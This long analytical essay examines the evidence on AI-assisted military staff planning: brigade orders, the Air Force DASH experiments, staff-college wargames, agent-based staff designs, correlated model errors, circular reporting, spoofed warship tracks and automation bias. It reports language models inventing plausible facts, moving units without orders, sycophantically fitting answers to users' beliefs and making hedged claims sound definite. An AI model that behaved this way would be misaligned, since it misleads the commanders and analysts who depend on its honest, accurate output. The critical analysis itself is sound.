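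The brigade had other advantages besides AI. It had spent a year preparing its tools. Its command posts used cables instead of Wi-Fi, hid in gullies and moved every 18 to 30 hours. Geronimo never found them, so the staff could plan without being interrupted by shelling. Bell and the captains are probably right that the software saved hours of typing, but their figures cannot separate that saving from the effects of preparation and concealment.

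### What the section chiefs caught

When a language model drafts the order from a transcript, nobody has to write it up from somebody else's notes. The captains say commanders' intentions get lost in that handover every day, in headquarters across the Army. But a language model that lacks the name of an assembly area tends to supply one that sounds right, whereas an officer writing up notes can ask the planner.

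The captains' list of errors fits this explanation. The section chiefs found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their advance), and plausible-sounding names of control measures that did not exist in the original order. They also found travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the bridge example, an hour's error in the guns' travel time would have put the guns on the road at the same time as the fuel trucks. The captains warn that any of these mistakes, in a published order, could have led units to miss a meeting or fire on their own side.

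The captains credit the chiefs' training and discipline for the catches. That may be right, but their list of caught errors leaves out any the chiefs missed, and they give no count of either. An example with invented numbers shows why a count would matter. Suppose an order contains 200 names, times and places, and the software gets four of them (2%) wrong. If the chiefs have a 90% chance of catching each error, there is a 34% chance that they miss at least one. Over three such orders, the chance rises to 72%. Tired officers who type orders by hand also make mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate for comparison.

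In the AI-assisted cycle, staff type less and proofread more. The captains think a brigade should not adopt AI until it has version control and named validators. They also point out that their tools ran in an unclassified training environment with good connections. In combat, jamming could cut a brigade off from tools hosted on a commercial cloud service, and its out-of-practice staff would then have to plan by hand.

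### Who devises the plan?

The brigade had its plans officer devise courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without AI. It then used AI to criticise them and help turn them into orders. The brigade did not allow the use of AI for the commander's intent, the short statement of what an operation must achieve.

Bell and his captains give different reasons for this refusal. Bell told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", so they are bad at deciding where units should go. Better models could remove that objection. The captains have a similar worry about terrain, but they also argue that choosing the decisive operation and accepting risk are the responsibilities an officer is commissioned for, an objection that would remain even if a machine did both well.

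The Army's research laboratory is working on the task that the brigade withheld. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a program that gives a language model excerpts from doctrine and mission details in text and images. The model proposes courses of action within seconds and revises them in response to the commander's comments. Goecks tested it in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, against a human expert and programs that had learned by trial and error. A game can score every plan the same way, which makes such comparisons possible, but it has known rules and a simplified map.

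The laboratory took COA-GPT to a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to DVIDS, soldiers can now draw on a shared map to tell the software what they want. That may help with Bell's objection, since a drawn arrow is less ambiguous than a sentence about the ridge north of the river. According to the announcement, planning will take seconds instead of hours or days, but it includes no results from the exercise. The program is described as a testbed, and the laboratory still wants to study, among other questions, how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs.

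### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers built planning tools and the Air Force compared the tools' performance with that of military personnel. After the first experiment, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, dealt only with choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched battle management crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude's comparison of the results. People working in the usual way produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes,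 while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan.

Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. In the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), officials were more positive, calling the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because the people made mistakes too. The only percentage given is for a single tool, whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. Officials said that one adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

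Checking takes up some of the time the software saves. If an officer needs one minute to check each machine plan, each one takes just over a minute in total, compared with a little over five minutes for a human plan. The software's speed advantage falls from 400 times to about five times, or slightly more if somebody checks the human plans too. That is still a large gain, but it depends on how fast people can check rather than on how fast the software can write.

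Extra options also create more review work. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer spending one minute on each would need five hours to review the options for one target. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. In practice the officer would look at the first few on the list, so how the software ranks options matters more than how many it finds.

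In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel and tools from seven teams worked on wider problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

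The 97% figure is for one tool. The Air Force published no average for the others, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical tool did better or worse than the people. A lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", meaning they were good starting points, not that 80% of them were valid.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, explained why the best tool outperformed the people. He had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations but had to plan for other domains, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of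 it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

So the 97% came from both software and careful human preparation, and the 48% came from people working outside their jobs. A headquarters that handed its planning to software because of these figures would probably find its own data messier and its officers better than those in the experiment. Organisers also simplified the weather, introducing effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the test is weak evidence that the tools had stopped choosing the wrong sensor for the conditions. Ohlund said that his team saw no invented facts in the outputs, but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

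### Wargames at the staff college

Once a staff has a course of action, its officers wargame it in turns, with a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction, and somebody has to judge what happens each time. The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, has tried giving that job to a language model. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by two instructors and four students, describes one trial.

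On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 students wargamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's task, purpose and location in a synchronisation matrix with a fixed format. Because language models reason poorly about space, a grid over the map gave every place a code. A language model then wrote 800 to 1,200 words on the results of the turn, with tables of losses, new positions and remaining supplies. The groups completed nine turns and part of a tenth in under three hours. Other student teams, working without AI, completed at most two.

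Comparing nine turns with two somewhat overstates the difference, because nine is the total for both AI-assisted groups. If the groups divided the turns, each played four or five. If they played all nine together, 32 officers were competing with teams that may have been half the size. The AI-assisted groups probably completed more turns, but the ratio is uncertain.

The student officers had to correct the model several times. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of missile salvos, stopped it from moving supply units without orders, and re-entered the situation when the conversation exceeded the model's memory. The article describes these checks as huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. At an ordinary 250 words a minute, the model's text alone takes three to five minutes to read. They may have read it before the huddle or divided it among themselves, but one person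 could not read the whole result in 90 seconds, let alone check it.

In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had not noticed. Software can help a staff with this kind of work because tracking fuel consumption requires arithmetic across many units and days, and tired people lose track of it. Once the students knew where to look, they could easily check the finding by adding up the same figures.

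In a second trial, one instructor and two students report in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* that when they described every friendly action to the model in detail, its judgements consistently favoured their own side. For their next course of action they ran two copies in parallel, one with detailed instructions and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the shorter instructions more realistic. A headquarters knows far more about its own plans than about the enemy's, so a model given everything the staff has written could easily be too optimistic.

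The same trial shows how hard it is to tell a machine's mistake from a person's. A friendly battalion of three companies was attacking more than five enemy companies to hold them in place. The model left the battalion at 75% of its strength and cut the enemy to 40%, which the staff thought too generous. Asked for its reasoning, the model cited the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack. The staff had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

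| Aircraft | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The paper concludes that the model's logic was sound. The figures do move in the right direction, and the exchange exposed an assumption that the staff should have discussed. But a model can respond sensibly to changes in support and still start from the wrong level. If the true result with full support was 60%, all four figures could be too high and still show the same pattern. To check the starting level, the college would need to compare the model with real battles or a validated combat simulation.

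AI also makes it easier to write more. In another college exercise, which the instructor Thad Weist describes in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), a model played the corps headquarters for 61 students acting as a division staff. One medical service officer with little targeting experience ran the model. The simulated corps's intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. They included updates to the commander's intent, which Bell would not let a machine write. Weist counts the extra length as depth but also warns of documents that are "voluminous but shallow". The longer summaries also gave the division staff more to read. If eight section chiefs each spend an extra half hour reading a summary, the headquarters loses four hours of staff time, which measures of how fast the summary was written would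 not include.

### Should the staff be smaller?

If software reads the reports and drafts the orders, a headquarters may need fewer people. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Matthew Strohmeyer make this case in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025). They argue that today's staff sections descend from Napoleon's headquarters and are too slow for a war in which software agents can plan in seconds. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit. Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three designs.

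In the networked staff, each section keeps a few people and gets its own agent, and the agents pass results to one another. The intelligence agent's estimate of where the enemy will go feeds directly into the fires agent's target list, and people review the output. This is the closest of the three to Bell's brigade, although his sections' bots served their own staff and the captains don't describe the bots passing results to one another. Its weakness is coordination, because agents for different functions could interpret the battle differently. In the bridge example, three agents might book the same road.

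The relational staff replaces the sections with several teams of AI agents. Each team covers all the functions and produces a whole plan. A commander might tell one team to plan a defence and another to plan an early attack, then choose between the plans. The person who does this is called a switcher. The design needs very few people, but it fails if the switcher is inexperienced, overloaded or dead.

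In the adaptive staff, a small group of people works with an AI planning agent. Other agents test the draft plan against supplies, readiness and expected enemy movements, and send back corrections, so the plan is never finished. The danger is delay or confusion, since a staff that keeps waiting for the next correction may not act, and an enemy can keep the plan changing by feeding in false data.

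Jensen and Strohmeyer held three workshops with experienced officers, but their scores came from language models. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini descriptions of the three staffs and asked each model repeatedly to rate how they would cope with three Chinese campaigns:

| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
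| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The report's summary says the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario, and Jensen repeats this in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*. But the relational staff scored highest in the landing campaign. The report also gives the adaptive staff's average as 4.39, when its three scores average 4.23. The other two averages are correct. Neither error changes the overall ranking, in which the adaptive staff comes first.

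The method is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because no staff planned anything in this test. Instead, language models rated written descriptions of the designs. Each design received 90 ratings, and the differences between designs are statistically significant, but that shows only that the models' ratings were fairly consistent. Models trained on much the same text may favour a design because its description contains words such as "feedback" and "adaptive", which management writing usually presents as good. The scoring also left out the existing kind of staff, so it cannot support the report's claim that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options faster than larger ones.

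The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had an interest in the subject, supported Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, as they state on the think tank's page. Strohmeyer used to run experiments for that office and now directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, and Jensen and Strohmeyer ask for years of experiments before anyone adopts it. Scale AI has since called for every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents, which would be a much better test than asking language models for ratings.

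### Faster products and shared understanding

In *AI Command and Staff* (2026), Aaron Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College oppose rebuilding staffs around agents. They say that current language models calculate unreliably, reason poorly about geography and lose information that no longer fits in their working memory. An agent would have to calculate, reason about geography and retain information many times in a row without supervision. They cite games at the War College, including one in which a player defended a flawed machine-generated plan, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal and their argument as mainly philosophical.

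Their deeper objection would hold even if the software improved. They think good staff officers "own" a problem, because soldiers will live with the results, and come to understand it by working through it. An officer who has spent the night trying to fit guns, fuel and bridging onto one road knows why the guns go second, and can probably say at once what to give up if the road floods. Officers who receive a finished matrix see the order without learning the reasons for it. Farnell warns of the same problem with dashboards.

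The 101st's experience partly answers this objection. Its planners still reasoned aloud together, and the software only wrote down their reasoning. Bell says that faster drafting gave the staff more time for wargaming, on average a little over four hours. They spent that time arguing about the plan, and if discussion builds shared understanding, the brigade may have ended up with more of it than a staff that spent the same hours correcting tables. The effect of AI therefore depends a good deal on what a headquarters does with the time it saves. Bell's staff used it for discussion, while the CSIS designs would use at least some of it to reduce the staff, leaving fewer people to discuss the plan.

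None of these trials measured shared understanding, though it would not be difficult. After the orders briefing, an observer could ask each section chief separately what the brigade should do if the crossing site came under fire, and compare the answers with the commander's. If the answers matched less often in AI-assisted staffs than in staffs that had written their own orders, the critics would have a strong case.

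### Initiative below, control from above

The US Army wants subordinates to act on their own judgement within the commander's intent, which it calls mission command. A picture that every level can see should help them do so. In 1991, a radio report of Iraqi tanks let two of the VII Corps commander's subordinates act without waiting for orders, and a shared map could let many more people do the same. A battalion commander who sees that the neighbouring unit has stopped at a minefield can slow down or send help without waiting for brigade to notice.

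The same map lets the brigade commander watch a single company. Suppose he sees it stopped 300 metres from a track that looks open and orders its captain to use the track. She has stopped because her scouts found mines there. The display shows her position but not her reason, and an order from a colonel is hard to refuse. Even when such orders are right, captains who expect them may start waiting for them.

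Wilcox and Metcalf think the speed that technology offers encourages centralisation, and the CSIS proposals partly support this concern. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect fewer layers of staff between the battlefield and the commander, and in their relational design one person decides between competing plans. But Jensen argues that headquarters have already grown so large that coordination itself threatens mission command, which relies on subordinates' initiative. Both views could be right, since a small staff with a detailed picture might free subordinates from paperwork but also make it easier to interfere with them.

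No experiment reviewed here compares how often commanders intervene with and without a shared picture. The best evidence, again from Bell's brigade, suggests that habits and training matter a great deal. Early in his command, Bell watched a squad leader radio a team leader about ten metres away. He decided that units had come to depend on their equipment, so he had them do their first live-fire training runs without digital systems.

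At Fort Polk, Bell's units avoided detection by staying off the radio except when they attacked. One battalion moved more than 17 kilometres around Geronimo and reached an objective in its rear before the opposing commander realised it was there. Bell had to accept that a company might be out of contact for four to eight hours, and he describes getting used to this as a cultural change for himself and his leaders. He could not have directed the company from the map during those hours, because its symbol would have been out of date.

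## How does one shared error mislead a whole headquarters?

When each section keeps its own map, a mistake on one map usually misleads only that section. Logistics may plan to use a bridge that no longer exists, but it learns of the mistake when the fires officer mentions the demolition. On a common picture, the fires officer sees the same wrong symbol as everyone else and has nothing different to mention. This is a common-mode error, one that reaches several people or checks at once because they depend on the same source.

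### Three checks that are really one

A scout might report a column of tractors as a battalion of enemy tanks. Intelligence, operations and logistics each look at the report, and each has a 0.2 probability of missing the error. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

Suppose instead that all three sections read the same machine-made summary half the time and work independently the other half. When they share the summary, they share one blind spot, so they either all catch the false report or all miss it. The probability that all three miss it is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, thirteen times the probability when they always work independently.

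The numbers are invented. They assume that the three sections are equally good, that one section noticing the error is enough to stop it, and that each section still misses 20% of false reports, as it did before. An inspector who examined the sections one at a time would therefore find each as careful as ever, although the headquarters as a whole was fooled far more often.

Real sections were never fully independent, because they read the same patrol reports and learned the same doctrine. If they already shared a blind spot one time in ten, all three would have missed 27 false reports in 1,000 before headquarters adopted the software, and the rise to 104 would be about fourfold.

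Giving each section a different language model would not make their errors fully independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it accepted the mistakes it shared with them and so overrated models weaker than itself.

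Forecasting is closer to what an intelligence section does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. A chief of staff who followed the majority of several bots could also reject a correct answer. These tests show that different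 models can fail together, but none used battlefield reports, so they don't show how often this would happen in a headquarters.

### A guess that comes back as confirmation

In circular reporting, information returns to the people it came from by another route and looks like independent support. For example, one scout tells the division that he has heard heavy engines in a forest north of the river crossing. An intelligence analyst writes that a tank battalion may be there. The fires section adds the forest to its list of possible targets. Logistics moves its fuel trucks to another road and gives the tanks as the reason, and the 1st Brigade copies the item into its own report to the division.

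At midnight, the analyst's replacement asks a language model whether anything supports the idea of a tank battalion. The model finds entries from fires, logistics and the 1st Brigade, and writes that several sources report tanks in the forest. Everyone has acted honestly, but the only evidence behind these entries is still one scout's report of hearing engines.

Counting one report three times can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that there are tanks in a forest, and scouts hear such engines three times as often when tanks are there as when they aren't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If her replacement treats the three entries as reports from three separate scouts, he multiplies by three each time and gets 27 to 1, or 96%. A commander who would have sent a drone to check if the estimate were 75% might order artillery fire at 96%.

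Staffs could already make this mistake with typewritten reports, but AI makes it easier. A language model can copy the same guess into every section's summary within seconds and word it differently each time, so the copies no longer look alike.

Tracking software has a well-defined version of this problem. Two stations may track the same object separately but start from the same earlier estimate. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) explains that simply combining their tracks counts that estimate twice and makes the result look more precise than it is.

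For example, a listening post locates a launcher's radio with an error of 200 metres. The estimate reaches the division by four routes, and the software treats the copies as four independent measurements, so it divides the error by the square root of four and records 100 metres. A drone then locates the launcher 400 metres from that estimate, with an error of 50 metres. The software calculates a combined error of 112 metres, and the gap between the two positions is 3.6 times as large. This exceeds the usual limit of three, so the software starts a second track and the map shows two launchers instead of one. With the correct error of 200 metres, the combined error would have been 206 metres and the gap about twice that, so the software would have correctly merged the two reports.

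*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes how this double counting, which engineers call rumour propagation or data incest, spreads through a network until its estimates are confident but wrong. To correct it exactly, the software must know the pedigree of every item, meaning where it came from and which stations have already used it.

Even then, a missing link can prevent the correction. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives the example of a station that receives two summaries, both based on the same two earlier estimates. If the station also has those estimates, it can subtract them and count each once, but if it never received one of them, it can't remove the double counting exactly. A headquarters that has lost contact with one of its brigades could be in the same position. Written summaries are even harder to correct,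 because a phrase like "several sources" gives the software no estimates to subtract.

### From "possible" to a plain symbol

A drone photographs something under netting in a quarry. The detector's score is just above the threshold, so the software flags a launcher. An analyst looks at the image, can't tell what it is, and writes "possible launcher, partly covered, recommend second look". A language model shortens this to "launcher under netting in quarry" for the shift summary. The target list has columns for object type and position but none for uncertainty. By morning, the commander's map shows an ordinary launcher symbol.

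With the less strict detector setting in the earlier example, only 31% of flags were right. If ten such flags go through these steps without a proper check, the map shows ten launchers where there are probably about three. The commander may then hold back the crossing because of rockets the enemy doesn't have.

Language models contribute to this when they make a claim sound more certain than its source did. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite scientific and medical sentences. They used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain, after checking its judgements against those of 129 people. Most of the five raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the rewritten version gave it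 as the explanation.

Repeated rewriting made this worse in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. A scout's report sent up from company to corps could be rewritten nearly as many times. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models, which did better on some tasks but not consistently.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for doctors or rewrite them for patients. The researchers tracked findings with a marker such as "possible" or "no evidence of". With ordinary instructions, about two in five of the findings kept in the output had lost the marker and become definite statements. Only about 2% became more cautious. Yet when asked directly how certain a phrase was, one of the models chose the right one of five levels 78% of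 the time. So the models can often recognise a doubt, but drop it when they shorten or simplify the text.

These rates may be too high for a whole military report. In complete radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found a change of certainty in only 2% to 5% of sentences, although their count includes sentences that expressed no doubt to begin with. People also drop doubts. In a rough comparison, human science journalists changed the certainty of 24% of findings, against 44% to 75% for models writing in a newspaper style. The journalists had different information and aims, so the gap only suggests that models do worse than people, and a tired watch officer could easily do worse than a journalist.

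### What nobody receives

Without special instructions, the models in Du and colleagues' test kept between 33% and 55% of the clinical findings. They left the rest out entirely, rather than repeating them without their stated uncertainty. A summary has to leave things out, and many of the omissions may have been sensible. But when a whole headquarters reads the same summary, everyone misses the same information.

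If four officers each skim a random half of the message log, the chance that at least one of them reads a given message is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If all four instead read one summary that keeps half of the messages, the chance is 50%. Software doesn't select at random, and it would probably keep a report of tanks. It is more likely to drop a message whose importance only one specialist would recognise.

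A patrol might mention fresh gravel on a farm track. A filter set up to find enemy units isn't designed to pick this up, and most officers would ignore it, but an engineer would wonder who had been strengthening the track and for what vehicles. If the filter removes the message before it reaches any section, the engineer can't raise the question at the meeting, and nobody else will know to ask it.

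Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that complex systems have progressively shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design. She wants militaries to strike a balance, since this shielding also lets people concentrate on harder decisions. A brigade with 25,000 drone reports in ten days can't read them all, but it can choose whether every section uses the same filter or each has its own.

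### Knowing where an estimate is weak

Anthony Pfaff watched the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting for four years. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College study, he argues that with AI, officers now spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. This shift has a drawback, because people learn where a picture is weak partly by assembling it.

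A logistics sergeant who phones every battalion each evening for its fuel figures might learn that one battalion rounds up and that another repeats yesterday's number when its clerk is asleep. An automatic feed delivers both figures on time and to the nearest litre. If the commander asks whether there is enough fuel to cross the river, the sergeant will know which number to distrust, but a successor who has only ever read the dashboard will not.

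Pfaff sees a similar difficulty in the system as a whole. Work is spread over so many people and programs that nobody understands all of it, so staff may have trouble detecting a fault or knowing how to respond to it. He repeats a well-known story about software that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was really detecting snow in the background. If all the launchers in a set of images were parked on snow, an officer might notice this while sorting the images by hand, but could not notice it from the symbols alone.

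This part of the case rests on argument, since Pfaff doesn't measure what staff forget when they stop compiling estimates. Compiling them also has a drawback. Harrell observed that people who have worked on the same plan for days stop seeing its flaws, so someone reading an estimate for the first time may well find a gap that its compilers missed, but that reader would still need some way to learn that the fuel figure came from a sleeping clerk.

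### Leading questions

Language models also tend to fit their answers to what the user believes instead of to the evidence, which is called sycophancy. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies that documented it. It could affect the two officers who disagreed about the destroyed bridge. The intelligence officer asks for signs that the enemy is withdrawing, and the model lists trucks heading north and a drop in radio traffic. The operations officer asks for signs that the enemy is preparing to defend the river. The trucks may be fetching ammunition and the quiet radios may mean discipline, so the model lists the same evidence for him, and both officers come away more confident.

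A shared belief is more dangerous to a headquarters than a disagreement, which the staff will at least argue about at the morning meeting. If the commander opens the day by saying that the enemy is withdrawing, each section may build that assumption into its questions. Intelligence asks where the enemy is withdrawing to, fires asks which roads to shell, and logistics asks how much fuel a pursuit would need. The three answers are consistent, but their agreement adds no evidence for the commander's opinion because each section started by assuming it was true.

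Human staff officers also tell commanders what they want to hear, but a commander can learn which officer is willing to disagree and ask that person first. This may not work with a section's bot, because its answer can change with the wording of the question.

Pfaff points out that when staff can't check a forecast or plan against the facts, their trust in it depends almost entirely on how well it fits their experience. A sycophantic answer is therefore especially hard to reject, because it will usually seem to fit.

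### Decoys and false positions

An enemy can exploit all these weaknesses. A deception has to survive several different checks when each section collects and judges its own reports, but one false entry in a shared picture can reach everyone.

A decoy deceives the sensor. If a detector has learned to recognise launchers partly by their camouflage netting, netting over a wooden frame may be enough to produce a launcher symbol. A false position signal deceives systems that accept an object's own report of its location, as trackers of friendly vehicles do. Corrupted data acts further inside the system, for example through false records in the shared database or misleading examples in a model's training data. Circular reporting can then reinforce the deception without further effort by the deceiver, because the staff's own summaries repeat the false item.

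One documented case involves the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites collect the signals, and public websites display them. Military software uses them too. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines AIS data with satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026).

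In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that Bjorn Bergman, an analyst, found a pattern that distinguished the nine tracks from genuine ones and searched a worldwide database for it. He found suspect tracks for nearly 100 warships, almost all of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021. He compared the tracks of 15 ships with satellite images taken at the same time, and none of the ships was at its reported position.

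The tracks were carefully made, and most appeared in places where a warship might really broadcast its position, such as the approaches to a port. One group of six false tracks showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland with five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships. To someone looking only at AIS, each ship would have made the others more believable.

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but witnesses and a live webcam showed both ships still in port. Four days later the Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting its true position that day, a false track could have placed it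 closer to the shore or made its movements look threatening.

Bergman could not establish who had produced the tracks. The BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that the false data appeared to come from shore-based receivers, but how it got there is unknown. Faking the data may not have needed much skill. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory quotes Todd Humphreys, an expert on navigation signals, as saying that a signal from the Defender would be easy to fake. Global Fishing Watch doesn't report that any headquarters believed the tracks, but the case shows that somebody could keep putting realistic false warships into a source that military software uses for almost a year.

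### When sharing exposes the error

The case is also good evidence for sharing data. Bergman exposed the false tracks by comparing AIS data with satellite images, and a common operating picture is meant to allow such comparisons. If one section had held the AIS data and another the images, each might have found nothing wrong. Once he knew the pattern in nine tracks, the common database let him find the other false ones.

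Pfaff makes this argument for AI-enabled headquarters. When separate sections hold the signals, images and supply reports, they have to combine this information through messages and briefings, and they can miss an anomaly or recognise it too late. In his example, software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is spread out too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would show which is true. He admits that his slow, fragmented headquarters is a deliberate straw man. The sections in the bridge example were fragmented in a milder way, since they didn't discover the clash over the road until they compared their plans.

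Having more viewers can also help catch errors. If each person has a 5% chance of noticing a misplaced symbol, the chance that at least one person notices is 14% with three viewers and 64% with twenty. This assumes that viewers look independently and speak up, which people in groups often fail to do, and that the display contains a clue to the error. If the word "possible" disappeared two summaries ago, adding viewers does not improve the chance of noticing.

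Sharing therefore helps most when the sources are independent and the staff can still see them separately. If a satellite image and an AIS track are both on the screen, the staff can notice that they conflict. They can't if the software has merged the two into one ship symbol, or has discarded the image because it showed only empty water. The staff also need to notice the conflict while there is still time to investigate it.

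The balance also depends on how good the software is. The table returns to the three sections and shows how many false reports in 1,000 all of them would miss:

| How often they share a blind spot | Each section misses 20% | Each section misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | fewer than 1 |
| One time in ten | 27 | 5 |
| Half the time | 104 | 25 |
| Always | 200 | 50 |

A headquarters that moved from the second row to the third would go from 27 misses to 25 if AI also cut each section's miss rate from 20% to 5%. If AI cut the rate only to 10%, the headquarters' misses would rise to about 50, even though each section would miss half as often as before.

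Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and a headquarters would need separate figures for each. An image detector can't be sycophantic, for instance, and if a language model doesn't receive the image, a decoy can mislead it only through the report.

The table's figures also hold only if errors are accidental. An enemy who finds the shared blind spot will exploit it every time, so the bottom row applies. Even the 5% is then too optimistic, because it is an average over all false reports, and the enemy will send the kind that the software misses.

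## How prone are soldiers and officers to automation bias?

The number of false reports a section misses depends partly on how readily its officers accept what the software shows them. Judging whether those officers are biased requires some idea of how much they should defer to the software.

Suppose an officer judging whether the vehicles in a photograph are tanks or decoys is right 70% of the time. A program that uses a different sensor is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of his. In 100 cases they disagree 34 times, and the program is right in 27 of those (79%) and the officer in 7. It is therefore sensible for the officer to always defer to the program, even though he will give up a correct answer in about one disagreement in five.

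When there are two possible answers and the officer and the program err independently, the officer should defer whenever the program is more reliable than he is in the case at hand. His reliability in that case may differ from his average score. If he has handled this type of decoy and recognises it 95% of the time, the program is right in only 32% of their disagreements, and he should keep his own answer.

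The calculation doesn't hold if the officer formed his own view from the same picture. If whatever causes the program to err also causes him to err, the program's 10 errors in 100 cases all fall among his 30. The two then agree in 80 cases and are both wrong in 10 of them, so their shared answer is right 87.5% of the time. An officer who thought he had checked the program independently would put that figure at 95%.

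### Where the concern came from

Concern about automation bias grew largely out of aviation research. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice when correct instruments in front of them contradicted it.

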